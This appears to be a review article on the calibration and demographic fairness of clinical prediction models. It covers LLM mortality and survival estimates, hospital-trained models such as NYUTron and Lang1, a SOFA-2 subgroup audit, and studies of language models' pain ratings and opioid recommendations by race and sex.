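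The models flagged 75 patients, and 16 had the outcome. If the cut-off was 50%, the predicted risks of the flagged patients alone add up to at least 37.5, so the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E) is at most 0.43. The best models in the study ranked patients well but apparently gave most of them a predicted risk above 50% of dying or returning to the hospital.

Overestimating everyone's risk also makes a model look fair on both measures. If it flags 15 of the 16 patients who have the outcome, two groups of equal size can differ in their true-positive rates by at most about 12 points. If it flags three-quarters of all patients, the ratio between groups will tend to be close to 1. The newer models may treat groups more equally than conventional ones do, but with this many false alarms they would have done well on these measures even if they didn't.

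The prompts may have encouraged the overestimates. An earlier version of the study, *ClinicRealm* (2024), prints them in full. The prompt with an example describes a 52-year-old intensive-care patient who is fully alert and apparently stable, and gives 0.3 as the sample answer for the risk of death. Only 17 of the 200 MIMIC-IV test patients (8.5%) died. A model that learned from this example would start at 30% for patients who were doing well. Adding an example raised GPT-4o's AUROC on this task from 0.76 to 0.86, but AUROC would not show any resulting harm to calibration.

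These prompts include the patient's age and sex but not race. Any racial difference in the estimates based on measurements must therefore come from the measurements or from how well the model interprets them in each group.

The test sets are too small to establish whether calibration differs across patient groups. With 17 deaths, a perfectly calibrated model would have an O/E between 0.63 and 1.58 across all 200 patients, before anyone divides them by race. If 8 of the 17 were women, each death would move the true-positive rate for women by 12.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also counted a missing answer as 50%. This is a sensible way to penalize missing answers when measuring accuracy, but it adds the same uninformative estimate to every group. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost always answered, so the rule matters mainly for the weaker models.

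### Written survival estimates for cancer

Cancer survival takes years to observe, so censoring is common. *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models* tests a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American research collection. The model read each patient's pathology report and details such as age, sex and cancer type, then estimated in writing the patient's chances of surviving one, three and five years.

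The language model's concordance was 0.746. Concordance is the counterpart of AUROC for survival times: the probability that, of two comparable patients, the one who died sooner had the worse predicted survival. A conventional model that used only basic details such as age, sex and cancer type reached 0.668, and one that used gene activity reached 0.751. The integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over the follow-up period, was 0.141 for the language model, 0.149 for the basic-details model and 0.135 for the gene-activity model. The language model's written estimates were therefore about as good as those from a model trained on gene activity. The small model trained to imitate these estimates did much worse when it wrote a number, with a concordance between 0.575 and 0.648.

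These scores describe all patients together. To check calibration in one group, an analyst can compare the average predicted survival with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which allows for patients who leave early. It multiplies the chances of getting through each successive period, counting only the patients still under observation:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j:\,t_j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

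Here $d_j$ is the number of deaths at time $t_j$ and $n_j$ is the number of patients under observation just before it. Suppose a group has 100 patients. During the first year 10 die, and at the end of that year 30 others leave follow-up. Of the remaining 60, 12 die by the end of the third year. Three-year survival is then 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. Counting everyone who left as a survivor would give 78%, and excluding them would give 69%. If the model's average survival estimate was 80%, that corresponds to 20 expected deaths per 100 patients, compared with 28 estimated from follow-up, so O/E is 28/20 = 1.4.

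For cancer, the comparison also has to account for tumour type. Almost all patients with breast or ovarian cancer are women and all patients with prostate cancer are men, so average survival will differ by sex in a mixed collection even if men and women with the same disease do equally well. A model could overestimate survival for women with lung cancer and underestimate it for women with breast cancer, and the errors would cancel out in the average for all women. The 8,902 samples in the collection would have to be divided by cancer type and then by sex or race, which would leave few deaths in many groups.

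## Audits of prognostic models trained on hospital records

A hospital can also train a language model on its own records. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on medical text, then use thousands of past admissions to train it to predict what happened to the patients. A prompted model such as GPT-4 has no information about a particular hospital's death rate unless the prompt includes it. A model trained on the hospital's records learns that rate from the data, so its predictions are much more likely to be right on average, though they can still be wrong for a small group of patients.

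### What fitting to outcomes guarantees

Training usually minimizes the log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The model computes the log-odds of death for each patient as $b + s_i$, where $s_i$ depends on the record and the constant $b$ is the same for everyone. The effect on the loss of a small change in $b$ is

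$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)$$

At the best fit, the model's overall constant makes the predicted deaths add up to the actual deaths, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is exactly 1 in the training data. If the model also has a constant for group B, the same is true within B. If it doesn't, the errors only have to cancel out across all groups combined, so O/E within B can differ from 1.

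Suppose a model gives each of 4,000 patients a 5% risk of death, and 200 die, as expected. Among the 120 patients in group B, 9 die instead of the expected 6. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.5 in group B and 0.98 among everyone else. A language model can often infer group membership from the record, so it could in principle correct this error without a separate constant for group B. But the correction would reduce the total loss by less than 0.1%, and with only nine deaths, the error could easily be due to chance. Engineers tend to stop training early to keep the model from memorizing individual cases, which can leave small errors like this one uncorrected.

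The guarantee also applies only to the training data. If the hospital's patients or treatments change, O/E can drift from 1 even across all patients combined.

### NYUTron and Lang1

NYUTron was an early example of a language model trained on hospital records at large scale. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained this small model (109 million parameters) to fill in missing words in 7.25 million notes from four New York hospitals. They then trained separate versions on recorded outcomes to predict five things: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, length of stay, burden of chronic disease and refusal of an insurance claim. The version that predicted death had an AUROC of 0.949 and outperformed gradient-boosted trees that used the variables from two standard severity scores.

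The article presents calibration curves for readmission only, one for 53,916 discharges after the training period and one for 29,286 discharges during a live trial. Jiang and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated overall. However, they divided every probability by the largest one before drawing the curves. If the largest was 80%, a predicted risk of 20% would appear as 25%. The change is small if the largest probability was close to 100%, but strictly speaking the curves don't test the model's original probabilities.

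They report results by group as AUROCs, again for readmission. AUROC was highest for patients aged 10 to 40 and lowest for those in their eighties. Among the five largest racial categories, it was highest for Chinese patients and lowest for Black patients, a variation they call mild. This could partly reflect which departments treated the patients, since AUROC was 0.90 in neurology but 0.68 in internal medicine outside oncology. A group with many internal-medicine patients would have a lower AUROC even if the model were equally accurate for similar patients in every group. The article gives each group's readmission rate but not its average prediction, so readers cannot calculate O/E by group.

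The successor, Lang1, generates text and can do all five tasks with one set of weights. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained it from scratch on web text and 80 billion tokens from the same hospital system's records. They then trained it on outcomes written as multiple-choice questions and estimated risk from the probabilities of the answer options. They tested it on patients from 2024, after the training data ended.

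Training on outcomes greatly improved Lang1's predictions. Before that step, its AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed close to or below 0.5, however many notes it had processed. Afterwards, the one-billion-parameter version averaged 0.852 over the five tasks, compared with 0.725 for the much larger DeepSeek R1, used zero-shot. The gap was much smaller for predicting deaths, where Lang1 scored 0.959 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest that general models have already learned many signs of approaching death because these are common in published medical text.

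They also report that Lang1 is well calibrated on all five tasks. However, they compared patient groups only on readmission, which they chose as the prediction most likely to change a patient's care, and found that the model performs "above chance across all subgroups". Chance is a benchmark for AUROC, where it means 0.5, but calibration has no equivalent. A model could perform above chance with an AUROC of only 0.55 and an O/E of 2 in the same group. There is therefore no published evidence that the risk of death predicted by either NYUTron or Lang1 is accurate for both women and men, or for both Black and white patients.

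### Models trained on coded records

Some hospitals train similar models on diagnosis codes, prescriptions and test results instead of written notes. The model treats each event like a word and learns, for example, to predict the next one. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared six of these models on 14 tasks, using records from Columbia University's medical center in New York and from MIMIC-IV. They first released the benchmark as FoMoH. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's internal representation of the patient, using up to 100,000 known outcomes.

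One task was to predict, 48 hours after admission, whether the patient would die during the stay. The table gives results for the two models with the highest AUROC and for the best conventional model. The gaps are absolute differences in AUROC, so they don't show which group had the higher AUROC.

| | Conventional model | CEHR-GPT | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia: AUROC | 0.914 | 0.939 | 0.941 |
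| Columbia: gap between women and men | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Columbia: gap between Black and white patients | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| MIMIC-IV: AUROC | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| MIMIC-IV: gap between women and men | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| MIMIC-IV: gap between Black and white patients | 0.077 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that the new models are fairer than conventional ones, but advise caution. For predictions of death, the evidence for this conclusion is better for sex than for race. The racial gaps of CEHR-GPT and MOTOR have standard errors between 0.009 and 0.016, so chance alone would produce absolute gaps of around 0.01. The conventional model's gaps of 0.034 and 0.077 are only 1.5 and 2 standard errors from zero.

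The paper's methods section defines the gap between groups for any measure, including calibration, but the tables give only AUROC by group and report calibration for all patients together. For deaths, every model had an ECE between 0.001 and 0.003. These values look excellent, but predictions for a small group could still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 2% in a group that makes up 5% of patients, and 4% of the group die. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 2, but the error adds at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to the overall ECE, which is about the size of the standard error.

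Calibration was worse when the researchers fitted the models to few known outcomes. At Columbia, the average calibration error across all tasks rose from about 0.01 to 0.07 or 0.08 for the new models, but only to 0.04 for the best conventional ones. A hospital fitting a separate output layer for a small group would face the same shortage of outcomes.

Race was also missing for 62% of the patients in the Columbia database and 45% of those in MIMIC-IV, so the comparison of Black and white patients excludes them.

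### SOFA-2 by age, sex, race, language and insurance

Intensive-care doctors have used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a bedside score, since 1996. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the score with data on 2.1 million patients and tested the new version on another 1.2 million, but didn't break down the results by patient group. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version by demographic subgroup in 64,015 patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 4,596 (7.2%) died in intensive care. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

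SOFA-2 gives points, so the audit first converted them into risks by fitting a logistic regression to all the patients, with the first day's score as the only input. It then checked those risks in each group. Because the regression was fitted to the same patients, the overall calibration intercept is 0 and the overall calibration slope is 1 by construction, and only the differences between groups are informative.

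In the table, an intercept above 0 means the score underestimates deaths in the group. An intercept of $\alpha$ means the odds of death are $e^\alpha$ times the predicted odds. The last column shows how many deaths this implies among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%.

| Group | Deaths | AUROC | Calibration intercept (95% interval) | Deaths per 100 at a predicted 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
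| Aged 18–44 | 346 | 0.85 | −0.44 (−0.55 to −0.32) | 6.7 |
| Aged 45–64 | 1,198 | 0.80 | −0.31 (−0.38 to −0.25) | 7.5 |
| Aged 65–74 | 1,019 | 0.75 | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.02) | 9.3 |
| Aged 75 and over | 2,033 | 0.72 | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) | 14.1 |
| Men | 2,523 | 0.77 | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.05) | 9.2 |
| Women | 2,073 | 0.77 | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.17) | 11.1 |
| White | 2,544 | 0.77 | −0.18 (−0.22 to −0.14) | 8.5 |
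| Black | 349 | 0.79 | −0.10 (−0.21 to 0.02) | 9.1 |
| Hispanic | 124 | 0.76 | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.07) | 7.9 |
| Asian | 133 | 0.74 | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.22) | 10.3 |
| Race unknown | 1,293 | 0.74 | 0.65 (0.59 to 0.72) | 17.5 |
| English-speaking | 4,102 | 0.77 | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.02) | 9.9 |
| Other language | 414 | 0.73 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) | 10.0 |
| Private insurance | 856 | 0.81 | −0.42 (−0.49 to −0.35) | 6.8 |
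| Medicare | 2,859 | 0.73 | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.20) | 11.5 |
| Medicaid | 559 | 0.82 | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.14) | 8.1 |

The score ranks patients by risk equally well among women and men, but at the same predicted risk, women's odds of death are 23% higher than men's (95% interval about 16% to 32%).

The pattern is reversed for language. The score ranks risk less accurately among speakers of other languages than among English speakers, but its average predicted risk is correct for both groups. The calibration slope for speakers of other languages is 0.89, so their predicted risks are somewhat too spread out.

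Age makes the largest difference among the groups with complete records. SOFA-2 doesn't include age, so an 80-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same organ measurements get the same predicted risk even though the older patient is more likely to die. On average, the odds of death at a given predicted risk are 2.3 times as high for patients aged 75 and over as for those under 45. The difference is smaller among very ill patients. At a score of 10, 24.5% of the oldest group and 19.3% of the youngest died, so the odds were about 1.4 times as high. A low score must therefore be much less reassuring in an old patient than in a young one. Age probably also explains most of the gap between private insurance and Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65.

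Ellen and colleagues describe calibration as similar across the documented racial groups. The data support this reasonably well for Black and white patients. At the same predicted risk, the odds of death are 8% higher for Black patients, with an interval from 4% lower to 22% higher. By contrast, several earlier studies found that the original SOFA score overestimated deaths among Black patients. For Asian patients, the odds are 23% higher than for white patients, which is as large as the difference between women and men. But with only 133 deaths, the interval runs from 2% to 50% higher, and one barely significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence of a difference.

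Calibration is worst for patients of unknown race, whom many studies leave out. They made up 14% of the sample but 28% of the deaths. Some may have been too ill for staff to ask their race. Their high death rate also pulls the fitted risks upwards for everyone, which is why the intercepts for white, Black and Hispanic patients are all below zero. These negative intercepts therefore don't show that the score inherently overestimates risk for those groups, and the useful comparison is between one group's intercept and another's. Excluding patients of unknown race would make the score look better calibrated by removing the group it predicts worst.

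Missing measurements are another possible source of error. A missing component counts as 0 points, the value for a healthy organ. The liver component was missing for 58% of patients. If staff order fewer blood tests for one group, its scores will be too low. The audit didn't test whether this happened.

### Error rates, calibration and age

An audit of a six-month mortality model at the University of Pennsylvania covered 41,327 patients. The false-negative rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the false-positive rate was 6.0 points lower. The auditors found no consistent difference between the two groups in calibration or Brier score.

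A model that underestimated Black patients' risk would produce both gaps, but its ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E) should then be clearly higher for Black patients than for white patients. An accurate model would also produce both gaps if a smaller share of the Black patients were at high risk, because error rates depend on the mix of high- and low-risk patients in each group.

Age can produce such a difference in mix. Suppose that 40% of older patients have a 40% risk of dying within six months and the rest have an 8% risk. Among younger patients, 10% have a 40% risk and the rest have a 4% risk. The model gives everyone the correct risk and flags the patients at 40%. In a sample of 1,000 white patients, half are older, while in a sample of 1,000 Black patients, 300 are:

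| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 100 | 76 |
| Deaths missed | 42 | 40 |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 34% |
| Survivors flagged | 150 | 114 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 13% |

The gaps of nearly 5 points in each direction are close to those at Pennsylvania, although no prediction depends on race. Applying the reweighting method of Pfohl and colleagues to age would show how much of a real gap comes from the patients' ages. Any remaining gap could come from an error for one group or from another difference between the groups, such as the type of disease.

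Age differences between groups can also hide miscalibration. SOFA-2 underestimates risk in old patients and overestimates it in young ones. If a score like this also underestimated risk for Black patients relative to other patients of the same age, and the Black patients were younger than average, the two errors would partly cancel and the calibration intercept for Black patients could be close to zero. So a finding of "no consistent difference in calibration" is most convincing when it also holds within age groups.

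Doctors use six-month predictions to decide when to talk to patients about the care they want at the end of life. Even if age explains the whole gap, the model is less likely to flag a younger patient who is dying, and that patient may miss the conversation. A lower cut-off would flag more of these patients but also cause more false alarms.

### The work behind an audit

Auditors at Stanford examined two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life. As the outcome, they used doctors' answers when asked whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a given period. Calibration in this audit therefore means agreement with doctors' expectations, and the audit would not detect a bias that the doctors shared with the model.

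They found no difference by sex in performance or calibration. But both models missed a larger share of the relevant patients among Hispanic men whose records gave their race as "Other". Separate checks by sex and by race could have made this difference look smaller, as they did with GPT-4o mini's triage levels. The difference is also hard to interpret, because people recorded as "Other" may have little in common.

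Poor demographic data was one of the main obstacles to the audit, which took 115 person-hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work for one person. Developing a model takes far more work, but a hospital with dozens of models would need a permanent team to audit them, and it would have to repeat the audits as its patients and software changed.

The SOFA-2 audit reports a calibration intercept and slope for every patient group, with intervals that show how large an error the data can rule out. Analysts could test prompted models the same way. To fit an intercept for each group, they need a predicted risk, an outcome and a group for each patient. The studies that tested GPT-4 and Qwen3-32B on hospital records had all three, but neither reported an intercept, a slope or an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio for any patient group.

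The group intercepts would be useful even for a prompted model that greatly overestimates everyone's risk. If a model doubles the predicted odds of death for every patient, each intercept falls by 0.69 and the differences between groups stay the same. But chatbots sometimes answer 0% or 100%, for which the log-odds are infinite. The analyst would have to either replace these answers with values such as 0.5% and 99.5% and check that the choice doesn't change the result, or use O/E, which can include them unchanged.

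## Pain ratings across race and sex

Hospital records show whether a patient died, but only patients themselves can say how much pain they are in. The standard for a model's pain rating is therefore the patient's own score from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain), and the average difference between the two takes the place of O/E. If patient $i$ reports a score $s_i$ and the model gives a rating $m_i$, the mean signed difference for the $n_g$ patients in group $g$ is

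$$D_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - m_i)$$

A positive $D_g$ means that the model underestimates the group's pain.

Groups can differ in how much pain they report, so a model that gives everyone the same rating may be wrong about some of them. In *Pain and Its Association with Survival for Black and White Individuals*, a study of advanced prostate cancer, Black men at one stage of the disease reported average pain of 26.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, and white men reported 19.1. The smallest difference that matters to patients on this scale is 5 points. A model that gave every man the overall average of about 20.5 would underestimate Black men's average pain by about 6 points and overestimate white men's by about 1. The pattern also depends on the condition. *Impact of demographic factors on chronic pain among adults* reports that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white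 Americans to have chronic pain, but those who have it are more likely to call it severe.

The error can also vary with the level of pain. Suppose a model gives a 5 to everyone who reports a 4, and a 7 to everyone who reports an 8. If three-quarters of group A report 4 and the rest report 8, and the proportions are reversed in group B, $D$ is −0.5 in A and +0.5 in B, although the model gives the same rating to patients who report the same pain. Spreading out the ratings, so that 5 becomes 4 and 7 becomes 8, would correct both groups.

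An analyst checking calibration at each level should sort patients by the model's rating, because sorting them by the pain score they report makes even a good model look biased. Suppose the model gives a 6 to all patients with a certain record, and half of them report 4 and half report 8. The rating is right on average, and the record gives no basis for a better one. But if the analyst sorts by reported score, the rating looks 2 points too high for the patients who reported 4 and 2 points too low for those who reported 8.

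### How people rate other people's pain

Auditors look for racial bias in pain ratings because researchers have found it in people. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) surveyed white laypeople and then 222 white medical students and residents about false claims of biological differences between races. In *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, Lujan and DiCarlo (2024) report that 40% of the first- and second-year students in that survey believed one of these claims, that Black people have thicker skin.

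About half of the trainees endorsed false beliefs of this kind. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended less suitable treatment. Trainees without such beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in treatment, according to the summary in *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*. Opposite errors like these can cancel out in an average over all raters. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that both Black and white Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain.

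The trainees rated descriptions of patients, so nobody could compare their ratings with a patient's own score. Studies in emergency departments can make that comparison. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, Alotaibi, Aljahany and colleagues found that most physicians rated pain lower than their patients did, which corresponds to a positive $D$ in the formula. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* cites a study in which physicians were more likely to underestimate the pain of Black patients than of white patients.

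### GPT-4 and Gemini Pro against 222 trainees

Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated the trainee experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Each trainee had rated the pain of one Black and one white patient of the same sex, one with a kidney stone and the other with a fracture, and then judged 15 statements about race and biology, 11 of them false. Deb and Rodman simulated a "twin" of each trainee by putting the trainee's age, sex and year of training into the prompt. They ran the prompts 25 times and counted a false belief whenever a model's answer was that a false statement was at least possibly true.

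| Rater | Median pain rating | Middle half of ratings | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 8 | 6 to 9 | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 7 to 8 | 9% |
| Gemini Pro | 6 | 6 to 8 | 24% |

Ratings did not differ significantly between Black and white patients, or between the models and the trainees. Deb and Rodman did find an interaction between race and false beliefs, meaning that the effect of the patient's race depended on the rater's beliefs. They split the ratings into 7 or below and above 7, and estimated

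$$\frac{\text{Black–white odds ratio for a high rating, with false beliefs}}{\text{Black–white odds ratio for a high rating, without them}} = 0.09$$

with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.64. If the analysis measured false beliefs as a share from 0 to 1, this figure compares a rater who accepts all 11 false statements with one who accepts none. Each additional false statement would then lower the relative odds of a high rating for the Black patient by about 20%, with an interval from 4% to 34%.

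An interaction this strong is compatible with no overall difference by race. Suppose raters without false beliefs have 1.3 times the odds of giving a high rating if the patient is Black, the direction Hoffman and colleagues found. For a rater who accepts 12% of the false statements, the odds ratio would be 1.3 × 0.09^0.12 = 0.97, which is nearly equal treatment. Deb and Rodman don't report the effect of race at zero false beliefs, so readers can't calculate the actual gap at any level of belief.

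They conclude that the association holds for models as well as humans, but the evidence is weak. The estimate pools all three kinds of rater, and the published table has no term that combines rater, race and false beliefs, which the conclusion would need. The nearest term for GPT-4, which leaves out the patient's race, has an odds ratio of 0.14 with an interval from 0.00 to 1,312.63. The data therefore provide almost no information about how false beliefs affected GPT-4's ratings, and the trainees may account for much of the pooled result.

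When a prompt describes a 25-year-old medical student, a high rate of false beliefs in the model's answers might reflect its prediction of what such a student would say. Doctors who ask a chatbot to rate a patient's pain don't normally give it such a role. The simulated trainees also differ only in three personal details and in random sampling, so 222 of them provide much less independent evidence than 222 people.

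When asked directly, a model can repeat one racial myth and answer correctly about another. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each. All four chatbots gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness. GPT-4 correctly answered in every run that Black and white patients do not differ in pain threshold, while Anthropic's Claude asserted a biological difference in some runs.

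### Forty patients in twelve versions

In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) took the notes of 40 real patients from MIMIC-IV with abdominal pain, back pain, headache or musculoskeletal pain. They removed references to race and sex, then wrote in every combination of six racial groups and two sexes. GPT-4 and Gemini each rated the patient's pain and recommended treatment for all 480 versions. Young and colleagues found no effect of race or sex on the pain ratings or on the choice, timing or dose of opioids.

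Gemini rated pain lower than GPT-4 did but had about twice GPT-4's odds of recommending a strong opioid. The abstract describes Gemini as more likely to rate pain as "severe", but the odds ratio of 0.57 means the opposite. A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, agrees with the odds ratio, reporting that GPT-4 most often chose "severe" and Gemini "moderate".

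The study compared groups and didn't test calibration. Broad categories can also hide small shifts, since a rating that changes from 7 to 9 may stay in the "severe" category.

### Ratings copied from the record

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, ran a much larger experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 short cases of acute pain, half of them about patients with cancer, and two physicians checked them. Each case had 34 versions. One gave no description beyond "patient", and the others described the patient's race, income, housing, sexual orientation, gender identity or a combination of these. Ten models answered ten questions about each version, giving 3.4 million answers. The average pain scores were almost identical across the groups.

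This result is less informative than it seems, because every case stated the patient's own pain score, and models tend to repeat a stated score. In a pilot reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026; a different Young from the author of the 2024 study) gave four small open models six cases with lines such as "Rates pain 9/10". Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 repeated the patient's number in every answer, Gemma 3 in 83% and Ministral 3 in 61%. If the models in the larger experiment did the same, their scores would match across groups whatever they associated with each group.

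When the patient's pain score is available, the model should repeat it, which makes $D$ zero in every group. The model's own estimate matters when the record has no score, for example because the patient can't speak, or when someone uses the model to question the patient's score.

The invented patients in the pilot rated their pain at 8.5 on average. For their main experiments, Young and Matthews replaced these scores with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room. The four models' average ratings were then between 7.1 and 7.7 when the prompt stated race and sex. These ratings were about 1 point lower than the patients' scores, a difference in the same direction as the physicians' errors, but we can't conclude that the models were wrong because the patients' scores were made up.

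### The best evidence on differences in ratings

Young and Matthews then tested 17 models, some at several settings, on the six cases and on 50 that a clinician wrote for an older test called Q-Pain. They compared white men with seven other combinations of race and sex, either stated or suggested by the patient's name. They used an equivalence test, which a comparison passes only if the 90% interval for the difference falls entirely within a set margin, rather than relying on the absence of a significant difference. Every comparison of pain ratings passed with a margin of 1 point. On the 50 clinician-written cases, all but one of the 238 comparisons also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point, and the largest difference was 0.17 points.

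With race stated, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than white patients', typically by only 0.03 points. Four comparisons were significant after correction within a single model, with ratings for Black patients 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than for white men. None remained significant after correction across all 1,386 comparisons in the study. Differences between women and men had no consistent direction.

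The choice of names in an audit can easily produce a false finding. Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of white men, but the gap was 0.13 points when the white man was called Greg Baker and only 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. An audit that used only the name Greg Baker would probably have reported a bias against white men.

Models' ratings also vary with the random seed. When Young and Matthews repeated an identical prompt with a different seed, Ministral 3 gave a different rating in 35% of pairs. Rating changes after an edit to the prompt are therefore evidence of bias only if they occur more often than this.

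These results make it unlikely that current models of this kind have a large racial or sex bias when rating pain from a short description, at least when they answer in a fixed format. Like other experiments that edit patient descriptions, they don't show that the ratings are calibrated.

### Why the opioid results disagree

In the experiment by Omar and colleagues, opioid recommendations depended on how the patient was described. In the non-cancer cases, models recommended opioids for 37.7% of patients without a social description and 41.0% of those described as Black and unhoused. In the cancer cases, the figures were 79.5% and 84.8%. Models also gave patients described as unhoused much higher scores for the risk of misuse, 4.27 against 2.84 for patients without a description. In the non-cancer cases, models were less likely to recommend opioids for people with low or middle incomes.

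| | Young and colleagues | Omar and colleagues | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 real patients | 1,000 written by a model | 6 drafted with a model, 50 written by a clinician |
| Models | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| Descriptions tested | Race and sex | Race, housing, income, sexuality, gender identity | Race and sex |
| Pain ratings | No difference found | Almost identical | All within 1 point |
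| Opioid recommendations | No difference found | Up to 5 points above the version with no description | Up to 10 points, but none significant across the whole study |

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Young and colleagues had 80 versions per racial group for each model. If a model recommends a strong opioid in a third of cases and the analysis treats the versions as separate patients, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

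$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23}{80}} \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

Two groups would then have to differ by about 15 points to reach significance. Differences of 3 to 5 points, like those Omar and colleagues found, would easily go unnoticed.

The choice of groups matters at least as much. Omar and colleagues report odds ratios for an opioid recommendation of 1.73 for Black unhoused patients, 1.61 for white unhoused patients and 1.64 for unhoused patients of unstated race. Housing has a larger effect than race here, but Young and colleagues didn't test it. Omar and colleagues conclude in their discussion that models recommend more opioids to Black people, but their text gives no odds ratio for patients described only as Black.

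These odds ratios also make the effects sound larger than they are. The change from 37.7% to 41.0% corresponds to an odds ratio of only 1.15. The published figure is higher, probably because the statistical method compares versions of the same case. In many cases, a model recommends or refuses an opioid however the patient is described. The description matters in borderline cases, where it can shift the odds considerably. The effect of cancer shows the same pattern, with an odds ratio of about 6 when calculated from the percentages and 111 when estimated with the statistical method.

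Models may also differ from one another. In the study by Young and Matthews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to white men, while Llama 3.3 70B offered them to everyone. An average over ten models can therefore differ from the results for individual models.

### A rating is not a treatment

Patients with similar pain ratings can receive different treatment. *Disparities in Pain Evaluation and Treatment During Labor* reports slightly higher average pain scores for Black women than for white women (1.83 vs. 1.77), but Black women were less likely to receive pain medication, even after adjustment for the scores. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients in which women and men had similar pain scores, but 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men.

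Language models' treatment recommendations can also change without a matching change in their pain ratings. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek rated pain almost 0.4 points higher but offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Two copies of Gemma 3, served by different software and at different numerical precision, rated pain almost identically, but one recommended the high dose about 24 percentage points more often. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Chinese models agreed slightly more strongly with statements about treating pain when the patient was a man (an average of 4.25 against 4.12 in one case). None of these differences shows that a model misjudged how much pain a patient was in.

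Pain ratings and opioid recommendations also need different standards. A patient's own score can show that a rating was too low. Whether an opioid was the right choice depends on the diagnosis, other medicines and the risk of addiction, so two patients who both report a 7 may need different treatment. A higher rate of opioid recommendations for a group could mean better pain relief or more exposure to a dangerous drug.

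### The comparison that emergency records would allow

No published study appears to compare a language model's pain ratings with patients' own scores by race or sex. *PAINT* (2026) is a collection of medical texts in four languages, with labels for pain and demographic details. It lists the reproduction of known disparities among the questions it could help researchers study.

*Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models* (Amidei, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of accuracy. GPT-4 read accounts by 43 people with fibromyalgia of living with pain and rated the severity of their pain from 0 to 10. Its ratings typically differed by about 1.2 points from those of experts who had read the same texts. They were slightly higher on average than the experts' ratings and less spread out. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the patients' answers to a standard questionnaire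 was between 0.43 and 0.49. With only 43 people, dividing the results by group would not have been informative.

Emergency records could fill the gap. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) used MIMIC-IV-ED, the public emergency department records from the Boston hospital, to study disparities in triage. Those records include demographic details, vital signs and a field for the pain score that patients give on arrival. A study could proceed as follows:

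1. Select visits with a self-reported score, and delete the score from the record along with any phrase that repeats it, such as "10/10 pain".
2. Have the model rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate $D$ for each group, and compare reported scores between groups among patients who got the same rating.
4. Change the stated group and repeat the ratings, to see how much of any error comes from the label.

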